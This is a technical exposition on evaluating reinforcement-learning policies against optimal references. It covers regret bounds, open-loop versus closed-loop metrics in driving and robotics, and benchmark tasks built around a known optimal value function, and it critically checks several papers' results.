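### Planning from one state at a time

Trajectory optimisation searches for a good sequence of actions from one starting state. A program simulates an initial sequence, changes it to improve the return, and repeats. For a 1,000-step HalfCheetah episode, this means choosing 6,000 numbers, which is much easier than filling a table with $10^{17}$ entries. If the simulator is deterministic, a fixed sequence can do as well from that state as any policy.

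Improving an action sequence through small changes can lead to a local optimum. Suppose a robot has to get around a long wall and the first guess takes it around the left end. Small changes will shorten the route until it is the best one on the left, but they won't reach a shorter route on the right, because the intermediate routes all go through the wall. Starting from many guesses helps, but no number of restarts can prove that the best sequence found is optimal.

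Model-predictive control reduces computation by optimising only the next few steps. It takes the first action, then plans again from the new state. For the cart with steps of length 1, planning over two, three and four steps gives $-0.5s$, $-0.6s$ and $-0.615s$, so even a short plan gets close to the correct $-0.618s$.

Other tasks require planning much further ahead. In the earlier example of two routes, a planner that looks 50 steps ahead misses the 5 points at the end of the longer route and wrongly chooses the shorter one. Adding an estimate of the value of the plan's final state can fix this, but the reference action may then be wrong if the estimate is inaccurate.

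An evaluator can grade an action by optimising twice from the same state, once freely and once with the agent's action fixed as the first step. The difference in return estimates the action's regret. If the plan that begins with the agent's action has the higher return, the free search missed the optimum, and the evaluator has found a better reference.

### Bounding the best return from both sides

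An evaluator who can't find the optimal return can sometimes bound it from above and below. In a deterministic simulator, the return from any known sequence of actions is a lower bound on the best return from the same starting state. If the simulator is random, a policy's average return is a lower bound on the best expected return, apart from sampling error.

An upper bound requires an argument about all policies. On nearly all DeepMind tasks, the ceiling is 1,000 because no policy can earn more than 1 per step. Reaching it would require the full reward at every step, including the first. But a pendulum that starts by hanging down earns nothing until it is nearly upright, and a runner that starts from rest needs time to reach the target speed, which some bodies may never be able to reach.

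Physics can tighten the upper bound. If someone proves that the pendulum needs at least 50 steps to swing up, the upper bound falls to 950. If a known action sequence scores 930, the optimum lies between 930 and 950, and an agent that scores 850 has an optimality gap of 80 to 100.

The same reasoning can prove that a single action is wrong. Suppose that after taking action $a$ the robot is certain to fall and can earn at most 700 from then on, including the reward for $a$. If a known sequence beginning with action $b$ earns 850, the regret of $a$ is at least 150, even though nobody knows the optimal action.

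Brown, Smith and Sun (2010) developed a more general way to get upper bounds for problems with randomness. Their method, information relaxation, lets an imaginary agent see future random events before it acts. This agent can do at least as well as a real one, so its average return is an upper bound. The bound may be very loose, so they subtract a penalty from the agent's return for using the extra information. The penalty must not lower the average return of any policy that doesn't look ahead.

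Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for correctly guessing a coin toss. An agent that can't see the coin averages 0.5, while one that can see it always gets 1, which gives an upper bound of 1. Now add a penalty that subtracts 0.5 for each correct guess and adds 0.5 for each wrong one. The penalty averages zero for the agent that can't see the coin. The agent that sees the coin now gets 0.5 whatever it guesses, so the upper bound falls to 0.5, which is the optimum. In general, the ideal penalty depends on $V^*$, but an approximation still gives a valid bound.

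This helps less with the standard robot tasks. MuJoCo's physics is deterministic once an episode has begun, so there is no future randomness to reveal, and the imaginary agent faces the original problem. Even in random tasks, this approach requires the imaginary agent's exact best return or an upper bound on it. A local optimum isn't enough, because it could be lower than the true best.

### Human actions as references

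Research on self-driving cars and robot arms often uses a different kind of reference, the action that a person took. Open-loop evaluation gives a policy the recorded situations and measures how far its actions are from the person's. The policy's actions don't affect which situations it gets next. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy controls the car or robot and has to act in whatever situations its earlier actions lead to.

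Open-loop tests are cheap, safe and repeatable. But a recording contains one acceptable action, and there may be others. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle in the middle of the road. Half of the recorded drivers pass 2 metres to the left of its centre and half pass 2 metres to the right. Three policies would get these scores:

| Policy | Result | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
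| Take the average path | always hits the obstacle | 2 m | 4 m² |
| Always pass on the left | never hits it | 2 m | 8 m² |
| Choose a side at random | never hits it | 2 m | 8 m² |

The policy that always crashes has half the squared error of the two that never crash, and all three have the same absolute error. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) describes the reverse problem on a motorway, where merging left and merging right can have the same error although one of them causes a collision.

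A benchmark can allow for more than one correct action by collecting judgements of several possible actions instead of a single recording. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists the Rater Feedback Score among current measures. This score compares a planned path with people's ratings of several candidate paths, so two different ways around an obstacle can both count as good.

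Action error differs from the loss that matters in two further ways. First, open-loop tests use the states that the human visited, while a policy's optimality gap is the expected sum of its regrets in the states it visits itself, as the first section showed. Second, even in the human's states, the same error can be harmless or disastrous. For the cart, squared error would be an ideal measure, because regret is 2.618 times the squared error in every state. For a robot picking up a bottle, the multiplier is tiny while the arm crosses the table and very large when the fingers close.

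### How well action error predicts driving

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) ran an early test of how much this matters in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained 45 driving models in CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested them at several stages of training. The reference actions came from an automated driver with access to the exact positions of everything in the town. The models controlled only the steering, and each evaluation consisted of 25 trips.

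In an unfamiliar town, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of completed trips had a strength of 0.39, on a scale from 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect one). Absolute error correlated more strongly, at 0.61. Surprisingly, giving errors more weight at high speed, or adding them up over several steps, did not improve on this. These figures cover only the half of the models with the lowest error. Leaving out the rest makes sense for choosing between good models, but it probably weakens the correlations.

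Two of the models had similar average errors, but one completed most trips and the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. One large mistake in a turn hardly changes an average over thousands of frames.

Changing the test images helped more than changing the error formula. When Codevilla and colleagues added views from cameras facing 30 degrees left and right, the strength of the correlation between squared error and driving performance rose from 0.39 to 0.77. The side views resemble what a car sees once it has started to go off course, and their reference actions are corrections. References are therefore more useful when they cover the states a poor driver reaches.

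Aich and colleagues repeated the exercise with 82 model variants and longer, busier routes in CARLA. Their main closed-loop measure was the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other violations. The two error measures that Codevilla and colleagues had recommended did worse than before, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.56. Aich and colleagues proposed giving more weight to errors in situations where the model is uncertain. They detect uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and checking how much its output changes. The weighting raised the correlation to 0.69.

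The improvement is plausible, since uncertain moments are often dangerous. But the new measure combines several errors using weights that the researchers optimised, and many of the 82 variants are the same networks with different settings, so the advantage may be smaller on unrelated models. On longer routes with a real remote-controlled car, plain action error predicted the driving score slightly better than the new measure.

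Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for different driving systems. For seven systems, distance from the reference path had almost no relation to the driving score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the numbers in their table give about −0.14. With so few systems, neither is distinguishable from zero.

A second measure did much better. NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded traffic, simulates a system's planned path for the next four seconds while the other cars move as they did in the recording. It scores the path on collisions, leaving the road, near misses, progress and comfort. Across eight systems, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score. Much of the improvement probably comes from scoring mainly the consequences of the planned path rather than its match to a reference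 path.

Even so, the cautious system SafeDrive ranked third by NAVSIM score but fifth in closed-loop driving, probably because it drove too slowly. In experiments by Aich and colleagues, the NAVSIM score also predicted driving performance less well than the uncertainty-weighted error did. Eight published results from systems with different sensors and networks aren't enough to show which measure is better. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) sensibly recommends reporting at least one test on recorded driving and one in which the traffic reacts.

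Action error may be more informative when the models being compared are similar. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study that found a consistent relation between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of models but not across families.

### How well action error predicts a robot arm's success

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 versions of such models on 49 simulated tasks. The rank correlation between squared action error and success was −0.61, where −1 would mean that lower error always goes with more success. For five versions that differed only in the amount of training data, the correlation was +0.90, so the versions with lower errors tended to succeed less often.

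Huang and colleagues then used an AI agent to watch the recorded demonstrations and mark the critical moments, such as grasping or inserting an object. Counting errors only in those moments strengthened the overall correlation from −0.61 to −0.78. Smoothing the predicted actions, as is done on a running robot, and allowing for small differences in timing brought it to −0.87. This is good evidence that errors matter much more at some moments of a task than at others.

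The results with real robots were less consistent. Each comparison involved only four policies, and in one of the eight settings the new measure still tended to score worse policies higher. In that setting, the test demonstrations came from different people than the training demonstrations, and a policy can look bad because it learned one person's style and is judged against another's. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure can misjudge a policy that solves a task in a valid way that no demonstrator used.

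*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) reports 930 trials in which a low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations, measured their errors on 25 other demonstrations, and tested 82 trained models. He trained one kind, Diffusion Policy, both with and without the idle period at the start of each recording.

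Within each kind of policy, models with lower error succeeded more often, but mostly because more demonstrations improve both error and success. Among models trained on the same demonstrations, error did not predict which would do better. When Cowling ranked the five sets of models trained on 200 demonstrations, those with lower error generally succeeded less often (the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90). The set with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials across all amounts of training data.

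Some of this reversal comes from the measurement, because Cowling compared 24 steps of action for some policies and 100 for another, and errors grow the further ahead a policy predicts. He also found a cause in the training data. In 96% of the trials with Diffusion Policy trained on the full recordings, the arm never moved. People had waited briefly before starting each demonstration, so the reference action for an arm at rest was to hold still. A policy that held still was correct on those frames, but it then stayed still for the whole trial. When Cowling removed the waiting periods, success rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70.

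In frames where the person delayed, the recorded action was probably never the best one for the task. A test set of demonstrations can't contain an arm that has stayed at rest for ten seconds, so it has no reference action for getting the arm moving again.

Cowling measured the errors of SmolVLA and π0.5 over 50 steps, so the two can be compared directly. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and π0.5 in 73%. In trials where the arm started moving, their success rates were 71% and 73%. The study covers one task in one laboratory, with dimmer light in the trials than in the recordings, so the exact correlations may not hold elsewhere.

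In *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study with a real industrial arm, a better action representation reduced prediction error, but every policy still drifted off course or got stuck. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) found that whether a small action error grows or dies out depends on the state. A network could partly predict this from camera images and the arm's position, though it was better at identifying risky states than at estimating how fast errors would grow.

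*Let It Be Simple* (2026) separates the effect of a policy from the effect of the states it reaches. It compares a full policy with a version that receives no information about the arm's own position. On recorded demonstrations, the two were about equally accurate, with an error ratio between 0.93 and 1.03. The researchers then took failed attempts by the second version in a simulator, restored the exact situation just before or during the grasp, and let each policy continue. The full policy succeeded from 94.4% of the situations before the grasp and 91.7% of those during it, while the other version succeeded from only 5.6%.

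The 5.6% is a somewhat unfair measure of that policy, because the researchers chose situations from which it had already failed once. The full policy's results are more informative because they show that the task was still possible in nearly all of these situations, so the other policy failed because of what it did next.

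## Building control tasks around a known optimal policy

Benchmark designers can build a control task by choosing the optimal value function $V^*$ first and then finding a task that fits it. This may take only algebra, whereas finding $V^*$ for a given task is usually infeasible. Control engineers call this approach converse optimality. Similarly, a teacher who wants a quadratic equation with the solutions 2 and 5 can multiply out $(x-2)(x-5)$ to get $x^2-7x+10=0$.

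### From the answer to the task

The designer works in four steps:

1. Choose the optimal value function, the costs, and the way actions affect the state.
2. Solve the Bellman equation for the part still missing, the drift, which is where the state would go next if the agent did nothing.
3. Check that the chosen value function and its policy are optimal for the finished task.
4. Give the task to the learner and keep the value function and policy for the evaluator.

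Nevistic and Primbs proposed the idea in 1996 for noise-free systems in continuous time. In 2019, Göhrt, Osinenko and Streif adapted it to discrete time and showed that a suitable drift exists exactly when $V^*$ is at least the cost of being in the state, for every state. The condition is necessary because the total cost from a state includes the cost of being there. Yaremenko and colleagues turned the method into a generator of reinforcement-learning benchmarks in 2025. In 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues added random noise, and Ouerdane and colleagues, an overlapping group, extended the method to value functions with kinks and tasks with hidden state.

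The check in step 3 uses an optimality certificate, a condition that proves a given value function and policy optimal. With $c$ for cost, so that lower is better, the Bellman residual of a candidate $V$ is

$$\mathcal{R}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] - V(s)$$

The policy and $V$ are optimal if the residual is zero for the policy's action in every state and never negative for any other action, subject to a condition explained below. Checking this is far easier than solving the Bellman equation because it doesn't require searching for $V$. If the check succeeds, an action's residual is also its regret, so the evaluator can use the same formula to grade every action the learner takes.

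### A worked example

Suppose the next state is $s' = f(s) + g(s)a + w$, where $f$ is the drift, $g$ describes the effect of actions, and $w$ is random noise with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. Each step costs $s^\top Qs + a^\top Ra$, as in the linear-quadratic problem, but $f$ need not be linear. The designer chooses $V^*(s) = s^\top Ps + v_0$, where $v_0$ is a constant that will depend on the noise. The Bellman equation becomes

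$$s^\top Ps + v_0 = s^\top Qs + \min_a\big[a^\top Ra + \gamma(f+ga)^\top P(f+ga)\big] + \gamma\operatorname{tr}(P\Sigma) + \gamma v_0$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives the optimal action:

$$a^* = -\gamma B^{-1}g^\top Pf, \qquad B = R + \gamma g^\top Pg$$

Substituting this back turns the minimum into $f^\top Hf$, where $H = \gamma(P - \gamma PgB^{-1}g^\top P)$. The terms that depend on the state must be equal on both sides, and so must the constants:

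$$s^\top(P-Q)s = f(s)^\top H f(s), \qquad v_0 = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\operatorname{tr}(P\Sigma)$$

Ibrahim and colleagues call the left-hand equation the energy equation. They solve it with

$$f(s) = H^{-1/2}\,S(s)\,(P-Q)^{1/2}s$$

where $S(s)$ is any rotation. A rotation changes the direction of a vector but not its length, so the designer can use a different rotation in every state, which makes the motion nonlinear without changing $V^*$.

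With a single state variable, take $P = 2$, $Q = R = g = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Then $B = 2.8$ and $H = 0.643$, and the energy equation says that $s^2 = 0.643f^2$. So

$$f(s) = 1.247\,s, \qquad a^* = -0.802\,s, \qquad \text{regret of } a = 2.8\,(a-a^*)^2$$

Without control, the state $s$ grows by about 25% per step, while the optimal action shrinks it to $0.445s$. From $s = 1$, the step costs 1 for the state and 0.643 for the action, and the discounted value of the next state is $0.9 \times 2 \times 0.445^2 = 0.357$. The sum is 2, as the designer intended. As before, noise with variance $\sigma^2$ only adds a constant to the cost, here $18\sigma^2$.

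The Bellman equation must also have only one solution, which Ouerdane and colleagues assume. Setting $Q = 0$ in the example shows why. The energy equation then gives $f(s) = 1.764s$, and $V = 2s^2$ still has a residual that is zero for its policy and never negative. But the state no longer adds to the cost, so an agent that never acts achieves the true optimal cost of 0. The false solution would also pass the checks in the generator built by Ibrahim and colleagues, which are that $B$ is positive, that the residual is close to zero on a grid of states, and that the state stays bounded under the supposed optimal policy. Their written assumptions allow $Q = 0$. A positive cost on every state variable rules out this problem in quadratic tasks like this one.

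The algebra is shorter in continuous time. With one state variable, the designer picks any function $h(s)$ and sets the drift to $\frac14 g^2V' - h$ and the cost to $hV' + a^2$, where $V'$ is the slope of $V$. The bracketed expression in the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation simplifies to $(a + \frac12 gV')^2$, which is zero when $a = -\frac12 gV'$ and positive for every other action. As with the cart, this action is only approximately optimal for a learner that acts in discrete steps.

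### Comparing learning algorithms with the optimum

Yaremenko and colleagues used generated tasks to test how much a small technical choice, the optimiser that updates the neural network, affects results. Ouerdane and colleagues report that Yaremenko's team generated 160 unstable systems with three state variables and trained PPO on each, using the Adam optimiser for half of the systems and a variant called RAdam for the other half. They divided each policy's cost by the known optimal cost to make results from different systems comparable. The variance of this ratio was 2.59 times as large with one optimiser as with the other ($p \approx 0.000017$).

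The choice of optimiser probably affects how consistent PPO is across tasks, which a comparison of average returns would not show. The p-value may be too small, though, because it comes from an F-test, which assumes normally distributed data. A ratio that can't fall below 1 but can be very large is unlikely to be normally distributed.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared five common algorithms on two families of noisy tasks. PPO and A2C learn only from their latest experience, while SAC, TD3 and DDPG store old experience and reuse it. One family imitates a robot arm with several joints, where a motor has less effect as its joint turns away from zero. The other imitates a wheeled vehicle whose controls act on its speed only after a delay. All algorithms faced the same starting states and the same random noise in the evaluation. These are the average excess costs, as multiples of the optimal cost:

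| Algorithm | Arm, varied starts | Arm, one fixed start | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 332 | 65 | 16 |
| TD3 | 59 | 1,530 | 12,200 |
| SAC | 165 | 1,510 | 7,760 |
| DDPG | 2,290 | 648 | 14,600 |
| A2C | 2,360 | 1,110 | 5,600 |

TD3 has the lowest excess cost on the arm with varied starts and the highest with a fixed start, so the ranking can reverse within the same family. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that varied starts give TD3 and SAC more useful stored experience, while PPO's cautious updates work better when every episode begins the same way. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The confidence intervals of TD3, SAC and PPO also overlap with varied starts.

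PPO performs far better than the other four algorithms on the vehicle task. Part of its lead comes from extra training, since PPO and A2C were trained substantially more on this task than the other three. But A2C still performed poorly, which suggests that extra training wasn't the only reason for PPO's lead.

A known optimum lets readers check how close a policy is to optimal, which they can't do from a ranking on an ordinary benchmark. Ouerdane and colleagues describe PPO as "near the certified optimum" on the vehicle, but its average excess of 16 means that its cost was about 17 times that of the optimal policy. A few starting states with a very low optimal cost may inflate this average, but "near" is still generous.

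### Difficulty settings with side effects

A generator should also let researchers change one source of difficulty at a time. Ibrahim and colleagues varied the strength of the controls by multiplying $g$ by a number $p$ between 0 and 1. Stronger controls generally increased the learners' losses. One explanation they give is that the optimal policy improves faster than the learners can. But $V^*$ depends only on $P$, the discount and the noise, so with those fixed, the optimal cost is the same for every $p$.

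The drift changes instead. In the scalar example, $f(s)$ is $0.898s$ with weak controls ($p = 0.5$), so the state returns to zero without any action. With strong controls ($p = 1$), $f(s)$ is $1.247s$, and the state grows unless the agent acts. The drift has to change because stronger controls would otherwise lower the cost, and $V^*$ would no longer be the optimal value function. The experiment therefore varied the strength of the controls and the instability of the system together.

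Their second explanation, that strong controls magnify mistakes, does hold. The multiplier in the regret formula rises from 1.45 at $p = 0.5$ to 2.8 at $p = 1$.

The two families are also less realistic than their names suggest. The vehicle's equations of motion add the distance travelled to its old position, but the drift formula rotates the position by the vehicle's heading. With the simplest choice of matrices, a stationary vehicle with a heading of 90 degrees would move a quarter of the way around the origin in one step. The two descriptions contradict each other, and the certificate applies only to the drift formula.

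Ouerdane and colleagues also describe a third family, loosely based on a quadcopter, which relaxes two restrictions. The noise can have any distribution with mean zero and finite covariance if it is independent from step to step, because a quadratic $V^*$ depends only on the noise's mean and covariance. The controls can also be nonlinear. The learner sends a command $u$, and the system receives $a = u + \eta u^3$, where $\eta$ sets how strongly large commands are amplified. The optimal $a$ stays the same, so the evaluator only has to find the command that produces it. With $\eta = 1$ in the scalar example, the correct command at $s = 1$ is −0.593, which produces the action −0.802.

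The algorithms did much better on this family, with average excess costs ranging from 59% for PPO to 218% for DDPG. PPO and SAC performed almost equally well. The experiment used only one combination of noise and amplification, so it can't show whether noise or amplification was harder for the learners.

### Value functions with kinks

The tasks so far have smooth value functions, unlike many physical tasks with switches or contacts. Ouerdane and colleagues therefore constructed a family with two state variables, $x$ and $y$, and a kink along the line $x = 0$:

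$$V(x,y) = \begin{cases} x^2 + 2\beta_+xy + 2y^2 & x \ge 0\\ 2x^2 + 2\beta_-xy + 2y^2 & x < 0\end{cases}$$

When $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ differ, the slope of $V$ jumps at the line, and so does the optimal action, which points in the direction of steepest descent. The drift points the same way, with strength $k$. Because $V$ has no single slope at the line to put into the certificate, the designer selects one of the two slopes and checks that neither the other slope nor any slope between them gives a negative residual. For the choice used in the experiments, where $\beta_+ \ge \beta_-$, this condition reduces to $(1+2k)\beta_+ \ge -\beta_-$.

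The researchers trained each algorithm for only 30,000 steps, or 150 episodes, with five random seeds, and tested it from 15 starting states. The gap is again the excess cost as a multiple of the optimal cost:

| Algorithm | Mean gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.05 | 0.73–1.36 |
| DDPG | 1.18 | 0.80–1.55 |
| TD3 | 5.04 | 3.05–7.03 |
| PPO | 5.14 | 2.06–8.23 |
| A2C | 12.97 | 0–26.47 |

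SAC's cost was about twice that of the supposed optimum, and PPO, which clearly did best on the vehicle, came fourth. The researchers note that such a short training run favours algorithms that reuse old experience. They also attribute the results partly to the jump in the optimal action, because the two groups of algorithms differed least in the configuration without a kink. This is reasonable evidence, although the configurations also differ in drift strength.

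It isn't clear which tasks these averages cover. There were five configurations, C0 to C4, and the last doesn't satisfy the condition. With $\beta_+ = 1.4$, $\beta_- = -1.9$ and $k = 0.01$, its left-hand side is 1.43, but it must be at least 1.9. The paper's text excludes C4 from the certified results for this reason, but the caption of the results table says that the averages cover "the certified configurations C0–C4". If the caption is right, some of the gaps have no valid reference.

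A more serious problem affects the paper's worked example, in which $\beta_+ = 1$, $\beta_- = -1$ and $k = 1$. Suppose the system starts on the kink, at $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, where $V$ is 2. Just right of the kink, the drift and the supposed optimal action both push left, and just left of it they both push right. The system therefore stays on the kink and slides towards the origin. It moves at speed $8y$ and incurs cost at a rate of $40y^2$, so the total cost is 2.5, not the 2 given by $V$.

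The policy isn't even optimal from there. Its sideways pushes cancel out, and the drift would hold the system on the line without them, so leaving them out lowers the total to 2.375. The certificate fails because it uses the slope and drift from one side of the line, but the system keeps switching between the two sides. The other configurations with a kink have the same pattern of pushes when $y$ is positive.

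A learner that followed the better policy from this point would still have a measured gap of about 19%. That is small compared with the gaps in the table, so the broad ranking may still hold. But the reference actions near the kink are wrong, and the family was designed to test those actions.

### Hidden state by design

Ouerdane and colleagues extend the method to hidden state by replacing the state $s$ with an information state $b$ and using the same algebra. As described earlier, the obstacle is that beliefs about continuous hidden states usually have no finite description.

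They avoid the problem by choosing $b$ in advance and inventing observations to suit it. In their simplest version, the learner observes the noise itself, and the summary changes according to

$$b' = f(b) + g(b)a + o$$

where $o$ is the new observation. An agent that knew this rule and the starting value could calculate $b$ exactly. The task therefore tests whether a learner can discover the rule and remember the result, but involves little of the ambiguity of a blurred camera image or a half-hidden object. The researchers say openly that this isn't a natural sensor process, and that the method doesn't solve hidden-state problems in general.

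### Tasks that reward copying a hidden policy

Pleiss and colleagues guarantee a known optimal policy in a more direct way. In their synthetic monitoring environments, a program generates a random policy and rewards the learner for matching it. States and actions are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The next state is

$$s' = \psi(s + aW + d)$$

where $W$ is a fixed table of random positive weights, $d$ is a fixed random offset, and $\psi$ folds each number back into the range from 0 to 1. As its input rises from 0 to 0.5, $\psi$ rises from 0 to 1, and over the next 0.5 it falls back to 0. If a state variable is 0.3 and the action and offset add 0.5, the sum is 0.8 and the next value is 0.4.

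The folding keeps states from bunching together. Pleiss and colleagues prove that if states are spread evenly over the range and the agent takes the same action in all of them, the next states are spread evenly too. The proof doesn't cover policies whose actions depend on the state, as they normally do. Folding also doubles small differences at every step, so two nearly identical states soon lead to unrelated ones, even if the agent takes the same actions from both.

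The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is a neural network with random weights, scaled so that its outputs spread roughly evenly over the range of actions. With one layer it is almost linear, and each extra layer makes it more convoluted. If $e$ is the average absolute difference between the learner's action and the network's, the reward is

$$r = \max(0,\ 1 - 4e)$$

The reward is 1 for a perfect match, 0.6 for an average error of 0.1, and 0 for an average error of 0.25 or more. The researchers chose 0.25 because it is the average error of an agent that always answers 0.5, which they say would get a return of 0. But that agent's error is sometimes below 0.25, and larger errors at other times don't cancel the reward it gets then, because the reward is never negative. If the four correct action values were independent and uniformly distributed, the agent would get about 0.12 per step, or 12 out of a possible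 100 per episode.

### Why these tasks barely test planning

In the default setting, the learner gets its reward immediately and no episode ends early. Matching the network then earns 1 in every state, and no action can earn more. The optimal value therefore depends only on the number of steps left, so an action can't change the optimal value of the steps that follow. The regret of an action is $1 - r$, the difference between the maximum reward and the reward received on that step.

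The transition rule has no effect on which action is correct. The designer could replace it with a random draw of the next state, or set the discount factor to zero, and the optimal policy would be the same. The task is therefore close to fitting a function from examples, except that the learner finds out only how far off its answer was. In the scalar example above, by contrast, doing nothing always minimizes the immediate cost, and $-0.802s$ is the correct action only because it reduces later costs.

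Other settings make learning harder without changing the optimal policy. The environment can deliver rewards together every few steps, so the learner has to work out which actions produced them. It can also withhold rewards for poor matches, or end the episode after a poor match. Matching the network is still best at every step, and the learner never has to give up reward now to gain more later.

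Pleiss and colleagues trained PPO, TD3 and SAC on tasks with 8 state variables and 4 action variables, changing one setting at a time, with ten random seeds each. PPO performed best with delayed rewards but was more sensitive to a minimum reward threshold. TD3 did very well on simple tasks, but its performance fell fastest as the number of variables grew. SAC was the most robust to larger tasks. They present these results mainly as a check that the environments behave sensibly, since the algorithms showed roughly the expected strengths.

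They also tested the agents on states outside the training region, such as a state variable of 1.3. The agent can't reach such states during an episode, because $\psi$ folds every number back into the range, so the evaluator has to feed them in directly. Performance, measured as $1 - e$, fell by an average of 1.38% just outside the region and by 5.10% in the furthest zone tested. These declines are larger than they sound, since an agent that always answers 0.5 already scores 0.75. An agent whose performance drops from 0.95 to 0.90 loses a quarter of its reward, which falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

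Agents that did better inside the region tended to lose more outside it. This may only mean that they had more to lose.

The meaning of "correct" is also less clear outside the training region. The random network produces an answer for any input, but training doesn't determine how the learner should extend the pattern beyond the range it has seen. A learner can match the network perfectly in training and then extend the pattern in a different, equally reasonable way. The CoinRun agents faced a similar ambiguity because their training rewards fitted both the coin and the end wall. The measured error shows how far the learner departs from the network, but that departure isn't necessarily a failure to understand the task.

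### Do the diagnoses carry over?

*MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) makes the same change to toy tasks and to Atari games to test how algorithms behave on tasks that researchers didn't construct. The standard toy task has 8 states and 8 actions, with random transitions that stay fixed during training. Researchers can add delays, noise or irrelevant information separately, and the task is small enough to solve exactly. Training a DQN agent on it takes about 35 seconds on one laptop core, compared with four days of processor time for an Atari game.

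In the toy task, every algorithm did well when rewards arrived immediately and worse as the delay increased. Rainbow was somewhat more robust than DQN, its simpler predecessor. The researchers then delayed the rewards in four Atari games. Performance dropped clearly in Q\*bert and less in Beam Rider and Space Invaders. In Breakout, it in many cases did not drop at all. The researchers suspect that Breakout already has a long delay between hitting the ball and breaking a brick, so adding a little more makes no difference.

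Random changes to the transitions also had broadly similar effects in the toy task and the games. In some games the noise improved scores, probably because the agents had been exploring too little and the noise made them try new things. The same effect appeared in some toy tasks.

Results from the toy task transferred modestly to the games. They predicted the direction of most effects but not their size, which depended on difficulties already present in each game that the researchers could not control. This is weaker than predicting which algorithm will perform best on an ordinary task.

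In their experiments on tasks with known optimal policies, neither Ibrahim and colleagues nor Ouerdane and colleagues check whether results on their arm predict results on a simulated or real one. Their rankings vary so much from one constructed family to another that it is hard to say which ranking should carry over. Ouerdane and colleagues accept that a good result shows ability under the constructed dynamics, "not deployment readiness".

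There are also good reasons to expect differences. Ibrahim and colleagues note that their tasks have quadratic costs, actions that enter the dynamics additively, and noise that has no extreme values and is independent across time steps. (They also list linear optimal policies as a limitation, which is too modest, because $a^*$ is linear in the drift and the rotations make the drift nonlinear.) Pleiss and colleagues say their environments leave out abrupt changes in the dynamics, severe bottlenecks and heavy-tailed distributions. Hopper's foot hitting the ground is an abrupt change, and many Atari games have bottlenecks, such as a key the player must find to open a door.

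The case for constructed tasks is stronger when an algorithm fails. If PPO can't get close to the optimum in a smooth, fully observed task with a simple cost, the cause can't be contact forces, a badly chosen reward or missing information. A researcher can then change the starting states or the amount of training and see whether the gap closes. The failure may not matter in HalfCheetah, but it gives researchers a specific hypothesis to test there, as the delays in the toy task did for Atari.

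Constructed tasks can also be used to check an evaluator's own methods. Before estimating an action's regret on HalfCheetah by searching from a saved state, as described in the last section, an evaluator can try the search on a generated arm, where the exact regret is available. If its estimates are wrong on the arm, there is little reason to trust it on the harder task.

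## Scoring single actions and tracing a failure to its cause

An evaluator who has reference actions can calculate a policy's match rate, the share of decisions in which its action belongs to the optimal action set. This number can mislead because some errors cost far more than others. Suppose two policies each make 100 decisions in a task without discounting:

| Policy | Errors | Regret per error | Match rate | Total regret |
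|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.1 | 50% | 5 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 95% | 50 |

Policy B has the better match rate but loses ten times as much return. It may also be easier to repair, since only five decisions need inspecting. Match rate is still useful when an evaluator knows the correct actions but not how much return the wrong ones lose.

In continuous tasks, a policy almost never matches the reference action exactly, so evaluators measure the distance between the two. Ouerdane and colleagues measure "policy error", the average squared distance from the optimal action. Distance can substitute for regret on the cart, where an error of a given size adds the same regret in every state, but not on their simulated arm, whose motors have less effect as the joints turn. In a one-joint arm with the constants of the scalar example in the last section, regret is $1 + 1.8\cos^2\theta$ times the squared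 distance, where $\theta$ is the joint's angle, so the same error causes 2.8 times as much regret at 0 degrees as at 90.

In the environments of Pleiss and colleagues, distance and regret agree by design until the average error reaches 0.25, where the reward falls to zero. Errors of 0.3 and 0.6 therefore have the same regret. Pleiss and colleagues use distance for their final evaluation because it still distinguishes between such errors. That is sensible for tracking what an agent has learned, although differences between errors this large don't affect its return.

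Action regret measures each error in units of return, so regrets can be added up. But it is the hardest of the three measures to obtain, because it requires the optimal values of both the action the policy took and the best action.

### Why the regrets add up to the gap

The first section stated that a policy's optimality gap equals the expected discounted sum of its regrets. The derivation starts with a single step. $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected value of $r_t + \gamma V^*(s_{t+1})$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The regret at that step is therefore the average of

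$$V^*(s_t) - r_t - \gamma V^*(s_{t+1})$$

Now multiply this by $\gamma^t$ and add up the first $T$ steps. Every $V^*$ term except the first and the last appears twice, with opposite signs, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,\text{regret}_t\Big] = V^*(s_0) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}r_t + \gamma^{T}V^*(s_T)\Big]$$

If rewards are bounded and the discount is below 1, the last term goes to zero as $T$ grows, leaving the optimality gap $V^*(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0)$ on the right-hand side.

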